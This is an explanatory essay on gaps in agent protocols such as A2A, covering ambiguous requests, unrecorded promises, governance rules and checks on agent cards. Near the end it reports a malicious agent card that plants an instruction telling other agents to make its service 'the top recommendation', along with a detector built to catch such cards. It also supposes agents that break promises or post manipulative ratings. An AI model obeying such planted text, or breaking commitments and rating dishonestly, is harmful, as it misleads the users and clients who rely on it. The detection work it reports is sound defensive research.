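The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* includes the sample message "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls", which a person or a language model would take as a request. "I can take the west" is harder to interpret, and A2A has no label to show whether it is an offer, a promise or a remark.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2026) criticises A2A and MCP for standardising the format of messages but not managing their meaning. A correctly formatted request for a flight to New York may leave out the airport, the date and the class. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in most of the 18 protocols it reviews, although it rates A2A better than most. A2A's "input required" state gives an agent a standard way to ask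 what a request means, but no rule requires the agent to ask, so it may guess.

A2A has no field for a promise such as B's to take A's western parcel in return for the eastern delivery. The western delivery would be a second task, and although both tasks can share a conversation number, neither depends on the other. If A completes the first and B then rejects the second, both agents have followed the protocol. If A drops B's parcel for a better-paid job, the task can end as "failed", just as it would if A's van had broken down. If messages were defined by social commitments, B's refusal would be recorded as a breach.

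Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for rules that groups of agents would need to make decisions together, such as voting, recording dissent and referring a decision to a person. They found that A2A partly covers one of the six functions on their list, group membership, and none of the others. One of the missing functions is a tamper-evident record of events, without which A and B could give conflicting accounts of a failed delivery. A2A is a protocol for delegating tasks, so its lack of a voting procedure is not a fault. Designers could add such rules as official extensions to A2A, but they found that nobody had done so by June 2026.

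### Can language models work out the meaning?

The obvious reply is that FIPA needed formal vocabularies because its agents couldn't understand ordinary language, whereas today's agents can. Fleming and colleagues tested part of this reply by giving two models ambiguous requests and comparing three methods. In the first, the model guessed. In the second, it was allowed to ask a question in its own words. In the third, it had to check the request against a *schema*, a list of the details required and their possible values, and ask about anything unclear. The table shows how often the model got an ambiguous request right.

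| Task and model | Guess | Free to ask | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

On flight bookings, asking a clarifying question in ordinary language produced most of the improvement. Asking helped less on general questions, partly because the models seldom did it. Sonnet averaged only 1.1 model calls per ambiguous question, so it usually answered without checking what the person meant.

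Fleming and colleagues then removed the lists of possible values and tested Sonnet again. It still scored 72 per cent on flight bookings, so making the model check each detail had been enough for that task. On general questions its score fell from 51 to 35 per cent, close to guessing. The schema had helped with these questions because somebody had already listed the possible meanings, and writing such lists is the kind of work that made ontologies laborious to build.

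The researchers, who work at Cisco, were testing their own proposal, and the program that answered the models' questions was always right. Still, the results suggest that models more often need a rule about when to ask questions than a complete shared vocabulary. Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining tests, in which a fixed message format helped the larger model, suggest something similar.

Neither experiment concerns broken promises. A may understand perfectly well that B expects the parcel by noon and still take the better-paid job.

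### Checking what agents say and do

Several researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Fleming and colleagues propose adding a layer above A2A in which agents agree on a schema, then check every message against it. They have tested the checking but not the part of their design that helps large groups reach agreement. *G2CP* has agents refer to entries in a shared graph of facts instead of describing things in words. Two agents that refer to entry 412 can't mean different parcels, but somebody has to maintain the graph, and the owners of both agents have to trust it.

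Agent cards need checking too, because a language model reads the description before it chooses an agent, and whoever writes the card can try to influence that choice. A2A lets owners sign their cards, which can confirm who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but the contents may still be false. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 cards and had two people examine them. The reviewers judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a service called Einstein and included an instruction to agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for certain requests.

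They also built SecCard, a program that uses a language model to look for such tricks. With GPT-5.5, it caught 25 of the 28 bad cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, which would shut out nearly half of the honest agents. SecCard checks only the card, so if A's card lists a modest 40 kg capacity for its van, the program cannot detect the weak lift.

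Checks on conduct have to use what agents did. Kang and Diponegoro describe ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum blockchain standard for public registers of agents' identities, signed ratings from those who have dealt with them, and independent checks of their work. B could leave A a low rating after a bad delivery for the next client to see, but it could also leave one after a good delivery to deter other clients and keep A's van free for itself.

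Conditional payment gives an agent a more direct reason to perform. One agent in the catalogue of cards belongs to Macaroon Network, a marketplace that says it attaches a test to every listing and releases payment only when the work passes. This would suit the eastern parcel, since a customer's receipt is easy to check. It would be much harder to write a test for advice about which road to take.
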